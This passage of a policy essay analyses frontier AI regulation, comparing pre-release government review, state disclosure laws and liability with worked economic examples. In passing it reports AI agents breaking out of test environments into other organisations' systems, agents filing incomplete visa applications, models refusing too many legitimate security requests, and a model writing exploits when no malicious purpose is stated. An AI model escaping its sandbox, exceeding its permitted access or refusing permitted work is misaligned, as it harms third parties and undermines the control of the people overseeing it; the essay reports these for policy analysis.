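Officials also became involved in choosing who gets early access, which lets organisations repair their systems before attackers have an equally capable model. In July the government launched Gold Eagle, which the White House (2026) describes as a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. Quartz (2026) cites a CNBC report that Gold Eagle would also decide which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House called participation voluntary but CNBC's sources disagreed. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, policy consultant De Mooy (2026) counts roughly 100 approved organisations and found no published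 criteria for joining them.

### The unpublished framework

On August 4 officials showed the leading developers the finished procedure for voluntary reviews but did not plan to publish it. Companies had commented on a draft, but nobody at the meeting could scan or photograph the final version, so those who saw it have had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

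Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people briefed on the meeting, reports that the framework covers closed models (those whose weights stay private) if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees may use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several agencies take part, and no single office is in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they would release, which should prevent the confusion that arose when outside testers evaluated an unfinished Mythos Preview.

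Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since a developer could otherwise train its model to pass them. Keeping the threshold secret is harder to justify, because the entry fee in the previous section deters developers of dangerous models only if they can predict how their models will do. De Mooy notes that export rules have long published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. She suggests doing the same for AI and setting a maximum review period. After that period, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its reasons.

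Secrecy also favours the companies included in the discussions. Fortune (2026) reports that much of the industry didn't know which models the framework covered or who would get early access. A small developer that can't find out the rules may have to delay releasing a harmless model or partner with a company that knows them.

De Mooy also reports that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. If so, the instruction had exceptions, because CAISI published its findings on the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. Americans could therefore read a government assessment of a Chinese model but not of the American models their hospitals and banks were using.

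The framework had no procedure for companies to report incidents publicly, a gap that became more obvious after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In late September developers signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". On October 4 he created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the task force was considering mandatory incident reports, partly because Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. Its recommendations are due within 120 days, by about the beginning of February 2027. At the start of December, developers were still working with a framework they couldn't cite and still faced the possibility of another export order.

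### National security or political leverage

The administration's critics mostly accept that some government control is reasonable, and the dispute is about whether anyone can check how officials use that power. In *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), five Democratic senators acknowledged that officials may have been responding to real security concerns. De Mooy calls review before release reasonable in principle, and Anthropic has said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

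Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the fullest argument that governments will abuse their control over releases. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that the export order made the voluntary framework compulsory in practice. He imagines an administration secretly giving the latest models to one party's campaign and not the other's, or holding back a model while allowing one from a company in which the president's family has invested. He also points out that the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic over a contract since February. The Cato Institute, on the other side of politics, also worries about abuse.

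The events of June fit this explanation, but they also fit an innocent one. Anthropic received an order and OpenAI only a request. That could reflect the administration's hostility to Anthropic or just timing, since OpenAI consulted officials before its launch while Anthropic had reportedly refused to pause. The government also restricted a company with which it was on better terms, and it lifted the order against Anthropic within three weeks. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the government's evidence, though a published standard would have made it much easier. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, summarises a similar point by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who argued in Lawfare that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

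Unpredictable government power does harm even when officials use it honestly. The senators warned that business customers, operators of critical infrastructure and allied countries might avoid depending on American models that could become unavailable without notice. Tech Policy Press reports that foreign governments were alarmed and that cybersecurity leaders urged the administration in an open letter to reverse the order. Some defenders had lost access to Mythos 5, a tool for finding flaws in their own systems, because of a bypass in Fable 5.

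### Evidence from drug approval

The US government has much longer experience with medicines. Since 1938, companies have had to submit evidence that a new drug is safe before selling it, and since 1962 they have also had to submit evidence that it works. The 1962 requirement followed the discovery that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in other countries. Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve the drug without better evidence of its safety.

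The FDA can approve a bad drug, as it may have done with Vioxx, or keep out a good one, as critics say it did with beta-blockers. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, estimated how the agency should balance these errors. By convention, a trial should give a useless drug no more than a 2.5% chance of passing. A higher limit would let through more useless drugs, along with their side effects, but also more effective ones. For each of 25 deadly diseases, they calculated the limit that would minimise the expected harm to patients from both errors.

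The best limit for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, was between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%. By this measure, the conventional standard is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer. The exact figures depend on how one weighs side effects against untreated disease, and in practice the FDA is more flexible than a single fixed percentage. But the study gives a good reason to assess a regulator's strictness case by case rather than in general.

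The same reasoning applies to AI. In the numerical example, where serious misuse costs 100, a regulator should approve a model unless the evidence is at least 2.3 times as likely to come from a high-risk model as from one that isn't high-risk. If misuse cost 300, only low-risk models would be worth releasing, and the regulator should block a model unless the evidence was at least 5.8 times as likely to come from a low-risk model as from one that isn't low-risk. The burden of proof should therefore fall on the regulator for moderate dangers and on the developer for extreme ones. The August framework, as reported, treats every covered model alike.

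Drug regulation also offers evidence about deadlines. The FDA has had target dates for its decisions since 1992, when companies began paying fees to fund faster reviews. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed their data. If the finding is correct, a 30-day limit on AI reviews could lead to a cluster of hasty approvals just before it expired, but with no limit, officials could delay a model indefinitely without refusing it.

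Several features of drug approval would work for frontier models. The applicant pays for the tests and gives the regulator the results in confidence, and the regulator explains its decision and monitors the product after approval. The tests are harder to copy. A trial of a few thousand patients predicts fairly well what a drug will do to the next million, because diseases don't change in response to the trial results. Criminals do change their methods, so a model that resists every attack in June may fail against a new one in July.

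The people at risk are different too, as they were with medical implants. A dying patient may reasonably accept the risks of a dangerous drug, which is part of the reason for a lenient standard for pancreatic cancer drugs, but outsiders have not agreed to the risks of a model's misuse. Drugs are also physical goods, so the FDA can keep most unapproved ones out of American pharmacies, whereas anyone can download a model's weights from abroad.

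### Models released abroad

The August framework doesn't apply to open-weight models, and under one of its clauses it can't be interpreted as restricting them after release. Officials told companies that they were considering extending it to these models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. For now, the government reviews models that their developers can withdraw, but not open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

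The exemption makes more sense for foreign models, because a voluntary American review gives a Chinese developer no reason to take part. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Kimi K3. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists other measures the administration has considered, including making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches and requiring licences to deal with the models' developers. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints after a developer has published the weights. Rules for hosting companies could reduce ordinary business use of Chinese models, but they won't stop a foreign criminal group that runs the models on its own servers.

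How much a national veto achieves therefore depends on how far foreign open-weight models lag behind. If an American regulator blocks the high-risk model in the numerical example, but an equally dangerous open-weight model appears abroad within the 150 days, attackers can do the same damage from then on. If American customers wouldn't switch to the foreign model, the veto forfeits the full 30 in benefits, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents more than half of the expected harm of 60. That requires a lag of more than 75 days. AISI's estimate of four to seven months is well above that, so a veto still makes sense for now, although it only delays the harm.

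Restrictions meant to keep hacking tools from criminals can also leave defenders worse equipped than attackers. The senators wrote that when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's network in July, the victim had to investigate with a Chinese model because American ones refused too many of its requests.

Governments can at least find out what is coming, as British and American testers did with Kimi K3. But the British and American governments had no authority over Moonshot, and only China's government could have stopped the release.

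## What does a duty to disclose reveal, and what does it change?

A duty to disclose requires a developer to reveal what it knows about a model but leaves the release decision with the developer. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of this kind for frontier AI, and the European Union has similar rules. Disclosure changes nothing unless somebody reads what the developer reveals and acts on it. It also isn't obvious that developers need a law to make them disclose.

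### Why silence can give a developer away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that sellers may voluntarily reveal even bad news if their information is verifiable, meaning they can withhold evidence but can't fake it.

Suppose that the harm in the numerical example fell on a model's customers instead of outsiders, and that customers paid less for a model the more harm they expected from it. If no developer published its test results, customers would expect the average harm of 22. A developer with a low-risk model, whose expected harm is only 5, would publish its results to get a better price. Customers would then realise that the silent developers had medium-risk or high-risk models, with an average expected harm of 39. A developer with a medium-risk model would now publish too, because its expected harm is only 25. Only developers with high-risk models would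 stay silent, and customers would infer from their silence that their models were high-risk.

Economists call this process unravelling. It doesn't happen when developers offer only their word, because any developer can say its model is low risk, but only one with a low-risk model can produce the test results to show it.

Unravelling works only if people treat silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in a laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. One participant, the sender, saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or stay silent, but couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess. In theory, a sender with a 5 shows it. Silence then means 4 at best, so a sender with a 4 shows it too, and the same reasoning applies to each lower number. A receiver who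 isn't shown the number should therefore guess 1.

In the experiment, senders showed favourable numbers and hid unfavourable ones. They hid more when they expected receivers to guess high after silence, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. A receiver who ignored the silence would guess 3, the average, so a sender with a 1 or a 2 would gain by saying nothing.

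People who buy AI models or are affected by them get little feedback of that kind. Serious misuse is rare, and by the time anyone learns what a developer withheld, the developer has usually released another model.

### Developers that never tested

A developer may also be silent because it has nothing to disclose. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, study firms that learn how harmful their products are only if they pay for a test. Customers can't distinguish a firm that is hiding a bad result from one that never tested. A firm that has a result therefore discloses it voluntarily only if

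h < E(h | N)

Here h is the expected harm from its product, and E(h | N) is the harm that customers expect from the product of a silent firm. They work it out as a weighted average:

E(h | N) = q·E(h) + (1 − q)·E(h | h ≥ E(h | N))

The weight q is the share of silent firms that never tested, E(h) is the average harm across all products, and the last term is the average harm among firms hiding a result.

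In the numerical example, still with customers bearing the harm, the outcome depends on how many developers test.

| Share of developers that test | Results that developers publish | Harm customers expect from a silent developer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Low risk | 23.9 |
| 50% | Low and medium risk | 28.3 |
| 90% | Low and medium risk | 46.4 |
| 100% | Low and medium risk | 60.0 |

When half of developers test their models, a developer that finds its model is high-risk can stay silent, and customers can't tell it apart from those that didn't test. They then expect less than half of the harm its model will do.

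A duty to disclose would expose that developer. But Polinsky and Shavell show that it also makes testing less attractive, because firms can no longer hide bad results and no longer look suspicious if they don't test.

For example, suppose each firm can sell 10 − p − h units, where p is its price and h is the harm per unit that customers expect. The product costs nothing to make, and its true harm per unit is equally likely to be 0 or 8. At the most profitable price, the firm earns (10 − h)²/4, which is 25 if customers expect no harm, 9 if they expect the average of 4, and 1 if they expect 8.

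With a duty to disclose, a firm that tests earns 25 or 1, an average of 13, and a firm that doesn't test earns 9. Testing raises a firm's average earnings by only 4, so if the test costs 5, no firm tests. Without the duty, every firm tests. Customers know this, so they assume the worst of silent firms, and a firm that skipped the test would earn only 1. After subtracting the cost of the test, firms and customers together gain 14.5 per product without the duty and 13.5 with it.

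The duty does better if some firms can test cheaply and others can't test at all. If half of the firms in this example could test at a cost of 1 and the rest couldn't test, the total gain would be 16.0 with the duty and 15.0 without it, because without it customers would buy too little from firms that had no bad results to hide. Polinsky and Shavell found no simple rule for telling when the duty is better than voluntary disclosure. In general, voluntary disclosure is better when the extra good news that firms discover and publish is worth more than the bad news they suppress, and the extra testing doesn't cost too much.

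A government can avoid the problem by requiring firms to run tests as well as disclose the results. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a government that could control testing perfectly should also make disclosure compulsory. But regulators don't know every test worth running. American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. The list of required tests for a frontier model would have larger gaps, because regulators can't require a test for an ability that nobody has thought of.

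### When outsiders bear the harm

Customers have much less reason to react when the harm falls on somebody else. Daughety and Reinganum, in *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, model customers who buy this many units:

(α − (1 − θ)·δ − p) / β

Here p is the price, θ is the probability customers assign to a unit doing no harm, δ is a harmed customer's uncompensated loss, and α and β describe general demand. Customers care about safety only because of δ. If outsiders bear the whole loss, δ is zero and θ disappears from the formula. The developer then sells as much of a dangerous model as of a safe one, whatever it discloses, so unraveling does not occur.

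Polinsky and Shavell reach a similar result for customers whom the firm always compensates in full. Those customers don't care about the risk either, so a duty to disclose makes no difference. But unlike a developer that pays outsiders nothing, a firm that pays for all the harm still has a reason to use what it learns.

Some customers care about outsiders or are at risk themselves. For example, a hospital that uses an AI service could be attacked by another user of that service. Cancelling its subscription wouldn't make the hospital safer, because the attacker would still have access. So disclosure has to work mainly through outsiders' precautions, lawsuits, the developer's reputation or an authority with power to act.

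Precautions are the most direct of these. A hospital that knows a dangerous model is coming can install software updates faster, keep backups offline and hire more security staff. Suppose that in the numerical example, with the harm again falling on outsiders, precautions cost outsiders 15 in total and halve the expected harm.

| What outsiders know | Expected harm without precautions | Harm that precautions prevent | Gain after paying 15 |
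|---|---|---|---|
| Only the averages | 22 | 11 | −4 |
| The model is low risk | 5 | 2.5 | −12.5 |
| The model is medium risk | 25 | 12.5 | −2.5 |
| The model is high risk | 60 | 30 | +15 |

Outsiders who know only the averages take no precautions. If the developer has to disclose, outsiders take precautions only against the high-risk model. This adds 15 in the one case in five where the model is high-risk, raising the average value from 8.0 to 11.0. If only a share t of developers test their models and so have something to disclose, the average is 8 + 3t, or 9.5 when half of them test.

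Even when every developer tests, disclosure closes only half of the 6.0 gap between the unregulated outcome and the first best. The developer still releases the high-risk model, which reduces total value by 15 even after outsiders have protected themselves.

Voluntary disclosure could achieve most of this. If developers with low-risk models published their results, outsiders would expect a harm of 39 from developers that didn't publish and take precautions against all of them, for an average of 10.25. But developers with low-risk models would gain nothing from publishing, so they have little reason to.

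Disclosure could do more by making lawsuits easier to win. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of having to pay 100 after serious misuse. Its effective damages are 10, so it releases everything. If published test results doubled that chance to 20% by showing that the developer had known about the danger, it would withhold the high-risk model, and the average would rise to 14.0. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* makes the related argument that the law's definition of catastrophic risk gives regulators and courts a standard they can apply.

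But the same pressure can discourage testing. Take a developer with effective damages of 30 and a test that costs 1. Without a duty to disclose, the developer earns 5.0 on average if it tests and withholds high-risk models, and 3.4 if it releases everything untested. It therefore tests, and average social value is 14.0 before the cost of the test and 13.0 after it. Suppose instead that it must publish the results for any model it releases, and that bad publicity from a medium-risk result would reduce its earnings by 3. Releasing medium-risk models is then no longer worthwhile, so a developer that tests would earn 4.25 before the cost of the test and 3.25 after it. Because it can earn 3.4 without testing, it stops testing and releases everything, and average social value falls to 8.0. If the law also required testing, the developer would release only low-risk models, and average social value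 would be 11.5.

### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

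New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York requires frameworks and release reports identical to California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls annual independent audits the most significant difference between Illinois and the other two states. In the European Union, the AI Act sets binding obligations, and developers of general-purpose models can sign a code of practice to show that they comply.

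| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | August 2025 |
| What the public gets | Safety framework and a summary of risk assessments for each model | The same | The same, plus a summary of each audit and a redacted audit report | Summaries, where the public needs them to assess or reduce risks |
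| What an authority gets | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports and a statement of who owns the developer | Incident reports and audit reports | The framework and a detailed report on each model |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

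The EU therefore relies more than the states on confidential detail and less on public summaries. Its threshold is also a tenth of theirs, at 10²⁵ operations. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* notes that the European Commission can add smaller models case by case.

California's largest penalty is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties. Under the EU's rules, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. Outsiders can't collect the penalties in California, New York or Illinois. Wilson Sonsini points out that the New York and Illinois laws expressly bar private suits, while California's law has no express bar but lets only the attorney general seek penalties.

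The authorities also have few ways to detect violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to check compliance and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 does protect employees who report serious dangers, and it bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version of New York's law dropped both audits and whistleblower protection.

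Illinois's audits will fill part of this gap. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that the auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety, have no financial conflicts, and judge whether the developer substantially complies with the law. But each developer writes its own framework, so an auditor could truthfully report that a developer had run every test it promised even if it had promised very few.

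Polinsky and Shavell's problem arises under the American laws because developers must disclose the assessments that their own frameworks call for. A developer that promises less testing therefore has less to disclose. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises SB 53 for producing a "disclosure of intent" instead of verified compliance.

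SB 53 also covers only some kinds of misuse. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape its developer's or user's control, or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who uses a model to attack hospitals but directs it at every step seems to fall outside the definition, even if more than 50 patients die. Morrison Foerster reports that New York uses the same definition. The EU's code is broader because it includes large-scale cyberattacks among the risks to be assessed, even when a person directs them.

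California lets a developer publish its summary on the day of the release, so a hospital might be able to start its precautions only once attackers had access to the model. The developer could restrict access to a hosted model while hospitals caught up, but it could not do this after releasing the weights openly.

Serious incidents have their own reporting deadlines. California gives developers 15 days to report one to its Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. The EU's code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

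But California's definition of an incident is narrow. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that amendments limited some categories to events that actually cause harm and reduced the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. When models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments in summer 2026 and entered other organisations' systems, apparently nobody was hurt, so the companies may not have had to report what happened. OpenAI has since asked California to widen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to monitor models in training and testing for behaviour that could breach a third party's security and expose confidential information.

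Advisers to California's governor recommended larger changes on November 18. They want the state to set baseline standards, require independent testing from training to deployment, widen incident reporting, and have the power to order a shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). State standards would remove a developer's incentive to promise little, and compulsory tests would raise t. Neither recommendation was law by early December.

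### What developers have revealed

Much of what SB 53 requires was already common practice. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025), Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, says the companies the law covers are "basically already doing these things". The law accepts a system card, which leading developers already published, as a release report. Mainly, these companies can no longer stop publishing when the news is bad or a rival publishes less. That may be one reason Anthropic supported the bill. An analysis for the California Assembly records Anthropic's support and the opposition of several technology trade groups.

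Making promises binding also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which can go further, as a voluntary document. A company that breaks a voluntary policy may embarrass itself, but it doesn't violate SB 53's requirement that developers follow their frameworks.

Publishing a framework lets outsiders compare a developer's conduct with its promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The group could make its case only because OpenAI had published both the framework and a safety report on the model. The dispute also gives other developers a reason to prefer a vague framework.

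It is too early to say what the incident reports have revealed. SB 53 keeps individual reports out of public records, and the first official summary, with anonymous totals, isn't due until January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, treats the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Governments risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed if they wait. On this view, SB 53 succeeds if legislators know more in a few years, even if it hasn't stopped any releases. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls compulsory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

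That is a fair defence of a first law, but it depends on officials receiving information they can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines the models that developers use for their own research, which outsiders know least about. California requires summaries of the risks from internal use, and the EU's code calls for a description of how the developer has used the model and expects to use it. Charnock and colleagues find that neither specifies what information about internal use developers should disclose or make public. A developer could satisfy California's requirement with a few general paragraphs every three months.

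They propose questions that would be harder to answer vaguely. How do internal models score on standard tests of AI research ability, and what share of the company's computing power do they use? How long do they work without human direction? What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review? Has anyone tried to make the model fool the systems that monitor it? Developers would update their test scores after each major change to an internal model, or at least every 90 days.

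Developers have volunteered some of this information. Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview had made its staff four times as productive on average, and that they used it widely during the later stages of its development. Anthropic also let an outside researcher, David Rein of the evaluation group METR, spend three weeks attacking some of its internal monitoring and security systems. He found several new vulnerabilities, which Anthropic couldn't have included in a summary of its own because it didn't know about them.

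### What to publish and what to report in confidence

Developers object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. SB 53 lets them redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. As far as those concerns allow, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and they must keep the full version for five years. Honest developers need this protection, but it could also be used to hide a bad test result. Readers couldn't tell if that had happened, though an official who can demand the full version could.

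The secrets are often about how a company builds its models, not how dangerous they are. A hospital doesn't need to know the training methods that a competitor would like to learn. Test results are less commercially sensitive, though Charnock and colleagues warn that some figures could intensify competition. If a company revealed that it was moving most of its computing power to internal research, for example, its rivals might do the same.

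Disclosure can also help attackers. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 would help write exploits if the user did not state a malicious purpose, which could warn security teams but also show criminals how to avoid a refusal.

Even a small effect of this kind could outweigh the benefits of publishing. In the numerical example, disclosure yields a gain of at most 3.0 by letting outsiders take precautions. If published details raised every model's probability of serious misuse by 3.3 percentage points, the extra harm would cancel that gain. Most of the extra harm would come from low-risk and medium-risk models, because they make up 80% of releases and outsiders take no precautions against them.

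Outsiders need to know only whether a model is high risk, and an authority that had read the confidential report could tell them that without explaining how to misuse the model. Even if the authority sometimes issued a warning for a low-risk or medium-risk model by mistake, precautions would be worthwhile as long as at least 37% of its warnings were right. But the authority has to be able to interpret the reports, and California sends its reports to an agency whose main job is responding to disasters.

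Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, suggest who should receive which information. Only governments would receive details of training and upcoming models, which are the most commercially sensitive. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive information about dangerous capabilities, safety tests, safeguards and incidents, including near misses. A developer would get this information only if it shared its own, which gives it a reason to take part. Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap, since a safety technique can also be a commercial advantage.

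A division like this suits frontier models better than full publication, but it weakens the other ways disclosure could work. Customers, employees and journalists can't react to a confidential report, and a plaintiff may never learn that it exists. Developers should therefore have to publish their overall conclusions about each danger and the safeguards they promise, even if the methods behind them stay confidential.

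Delaying disclosure can also help. Software researchers who find a flaw commonly tell the manufacturer first and publish the details later, often after 90 days, to allow time for a repair. The developer of a hosted model could likewise fix a weakness in its safeguards before publishing the details. A developer that has released a model's weights can't repair the copies people have already downloaded, so attackers could still use the weakness after publication, however long the developer waited.

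## Does a regulator's veto do better than disclosure, and can they be combined?

A veto keeps a dangerous model off the market, while disclosure leaves it there and lets outsiders prepare for it. Blocking the model prevents more harm, but a regulator with a veto can also block models worth releasing.

In the numerical example, suppose a regulator blocks a share d of high-risk models and wrongly blocks a share f of the others. The average value is

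14(1 − f) − 6(1 − d)

The first term is the first-best value minus what the wrongly blocked models would have been worth. The second is the loss from high-risk models that the regulator misses. Full disclosure, where every developer tests its model and outsiders take precautions against the high-risk ones, is worth 11.0. The veto therefore does better only if

d > 0.5 + 2.33f

A regulator that never blocks a good model does better than disclosure only if it catches more than half of the high-risk ones. If it wrongly blocks 10% of good models, it has to catch more than 73%. If it wrongly blocks more than 21%, it does worse than disclosure even if it catches every high-risk model. False alarms matter this much because 80% of the models in the example are worth releasing.

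A government can also combine a veto with mandatory disclosure. Outsiders can then protect themselves against the high-risk models that the regulator misses, which halves the loss from each one. The average value becomes 14(1 − f) − 3(1 − d). The table compares the arrangements for a regulator that catches 70% of high-risk models (d = 0.7) and wrongly blocks 10% of the others (f = 0.1).

| Arrangement | Original mix (20% high risk) | Riskier mix (40% high risk) |
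|---|---|---|
| Veto alone | 10.8 | 6.3 |
| Disclosure alone | 11.0 | 5.0 |
| Both | 11.7 | 8.1 |
| First best | 14.0 | 11.0 |

With the original mix of good and dangerous models, the veto and disclosure perform almost equally well. When dangerous models are more common, the veto is clearly better, because there are fewer good models it could block and because, under disclosure, outsiders would have to pay for precautions more often.

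In this example, adding disclosure to a veto always helps, provided that it doesn't discourage testing or teach attackers anything. If disclosure is already in place, a veto helps only when d is more than 4.7 times f, compared with 2.3 times f without disclosure. The threshold is higher because a missed model does less damage when hospitals are ready for it, so a regulator should want stronger evidence before it blocks anything. With disclosure, a regulator that acted only in the clearest cases, catching 30% of high-risk models with no false alarms, would achieve 11.9, slightly better than the 11.7 from the more active regulator in the table.

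Even when developers disclose everything, a regulator can make mistakes, because its officials work to deadlines and under political pressure and may misread the evidence. If they understood every disclosure and acted on it, they would reach the first best. Others may misread the evidence too, but the figure of 11.7 assumes that a hospital recognises a danger the regulator missed. A hospital that knew only that the regulator had approved a model would expect average harm to outsiders of about 16. Precautions would prevent 8 of that and cost 15, so the hospital wouldn't take them, and the average value would fall back to 10.8. A regulator that approves a model should therefore publish its doubts along with its decision.

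### How well outsiders can protect themselves

The example so far assumes that precautions cost 15 and prevent half of the harm. If they work less well, disclosure is worth less and a mediocre regulator can beat it. The last column of the table again assumes that the regulator wrongly blocks 10% of good models.

| Share of harm that precautions prevent | Value of disclosure alone | Share of high-risk models a regulator must catch to do better |
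|---|---|---|
| 25% or less | 8.0 | 23% |
| 40% | 9.8 | 53% |
| 50% | 11.0 | 73% |
| 60% | 12.2 | 93% |

The answer can therefore differ for two dangers posed by the same model. A hospital can prepare for better hackers, but no one can do much about a new pathogen, so a regulator may do better than a warning against biological weapons even if it misses most dangerous models. Precautions also take time, so a disclosure published on the day of release belongs nearer the top of the table than the same disclosure published two months earlier.

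### Whether the release can be undone

A regulator that can end a release doesn't have to be as sure before allowing it as one that can't. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023) study a regulator that can either block an activity in advance or let it begin, learn its effects and then order the company to undo it. They prove that the regulator should block in advance only if the activity's expected value is negative and undoing it would cost more than a certain amount.

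If the regulator's test flags a model from the original mix, there is a 64% chance that the model is high-risk, and releasing it for good would lose 12.7 on average. But suppose its gains and harms are spread evenly over its useful life, and the first tenth of that life reveals whether it is high-risk. It is then worth releasing the model and withdrawing it if it proves high-risk, provided that withdrawal costs less than 7. That might be possible for a hosted model, but not for an open-weight model, because released weights can't be recalled.

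The calculation favors hosted models because it assumes that attackers spread their work evenly, which they may not. If they did all their damage in the first tenth of the model's life, releasing a flagged model would lose about 30 on average, even if withdrawing it caused no loss. The power to withdraw a model is therefore a good substitute for a veto when misuse builds up slowly, as with fraud, but not when a single attack could do most of the harm.

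Companies can also make withdrawal harder. In 2014 American and European regulators approved Facebook's purchase of the messaging service WhatsApp, and six years later the American regulator sued Facebook over its acquisitions. Ottaviani and Wickelgren point out that Facebook had meanwhile begun to integrate the two platforms, which would make a break-up costlier. An AI developer that feared a withdrawal order could encourage hospitals and banks to build its model into their systems as fast as possible, or publish the weights.

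The threat of withdrawal may also improve a company's behaviour, and Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest this could explain why Facebook limited the forwarding of messages on WhatsApp. But it may deter a company from starting something worthwhile. In some cases the regulator does best to promise never to reopen its decision. That promise would be unwise for frontier models, because criminals may find a new use for a model long after its approval.

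### Whether developers have to test

Disclosure is worth 11.0 only if every developer tests its model. If half of them do, it is worth 9.5. A regulator that wrongly blocks 10% of good models then has to catch only 48% of the high-risk ones to do better than disclosure. A veto can also ensure testing by itself, since the regulator can refuse to consider a model submitted without test results.

A regulator that acts only after release can't do this, and Figueroa and colleagues explain why it may even discourage testing. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, a company that discovers harm in its own product gains nothing and is fined. If the regulator bans such products and imposes the largest possible fines for known harm, the company could avoid the ban by investigating, but the fine would take all its profit. The company doesn't investigate in either case. They conclude that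 a government that wants companies to investigate has to accept some regulatory decisions that would otherwise be inefficient, such as banning a product without proof even though its expected harm is small.

A government can also make testing compulsory without creating a veto. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises such a proposal, under which CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release but couldn't block any, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's effect would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. In the numerical example, if CAISI finished half of its evaluations in time and outsiders had no other source of information, the average value would be 9.5. With enough staff to finish them all in time, it would be 11.0, more than the veto alone achieves in the table above.

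### Adding liability

Regulation and liability fail for different reasons, so Shavell also studied requiring companies both to meet a standard of care and to pay damages.

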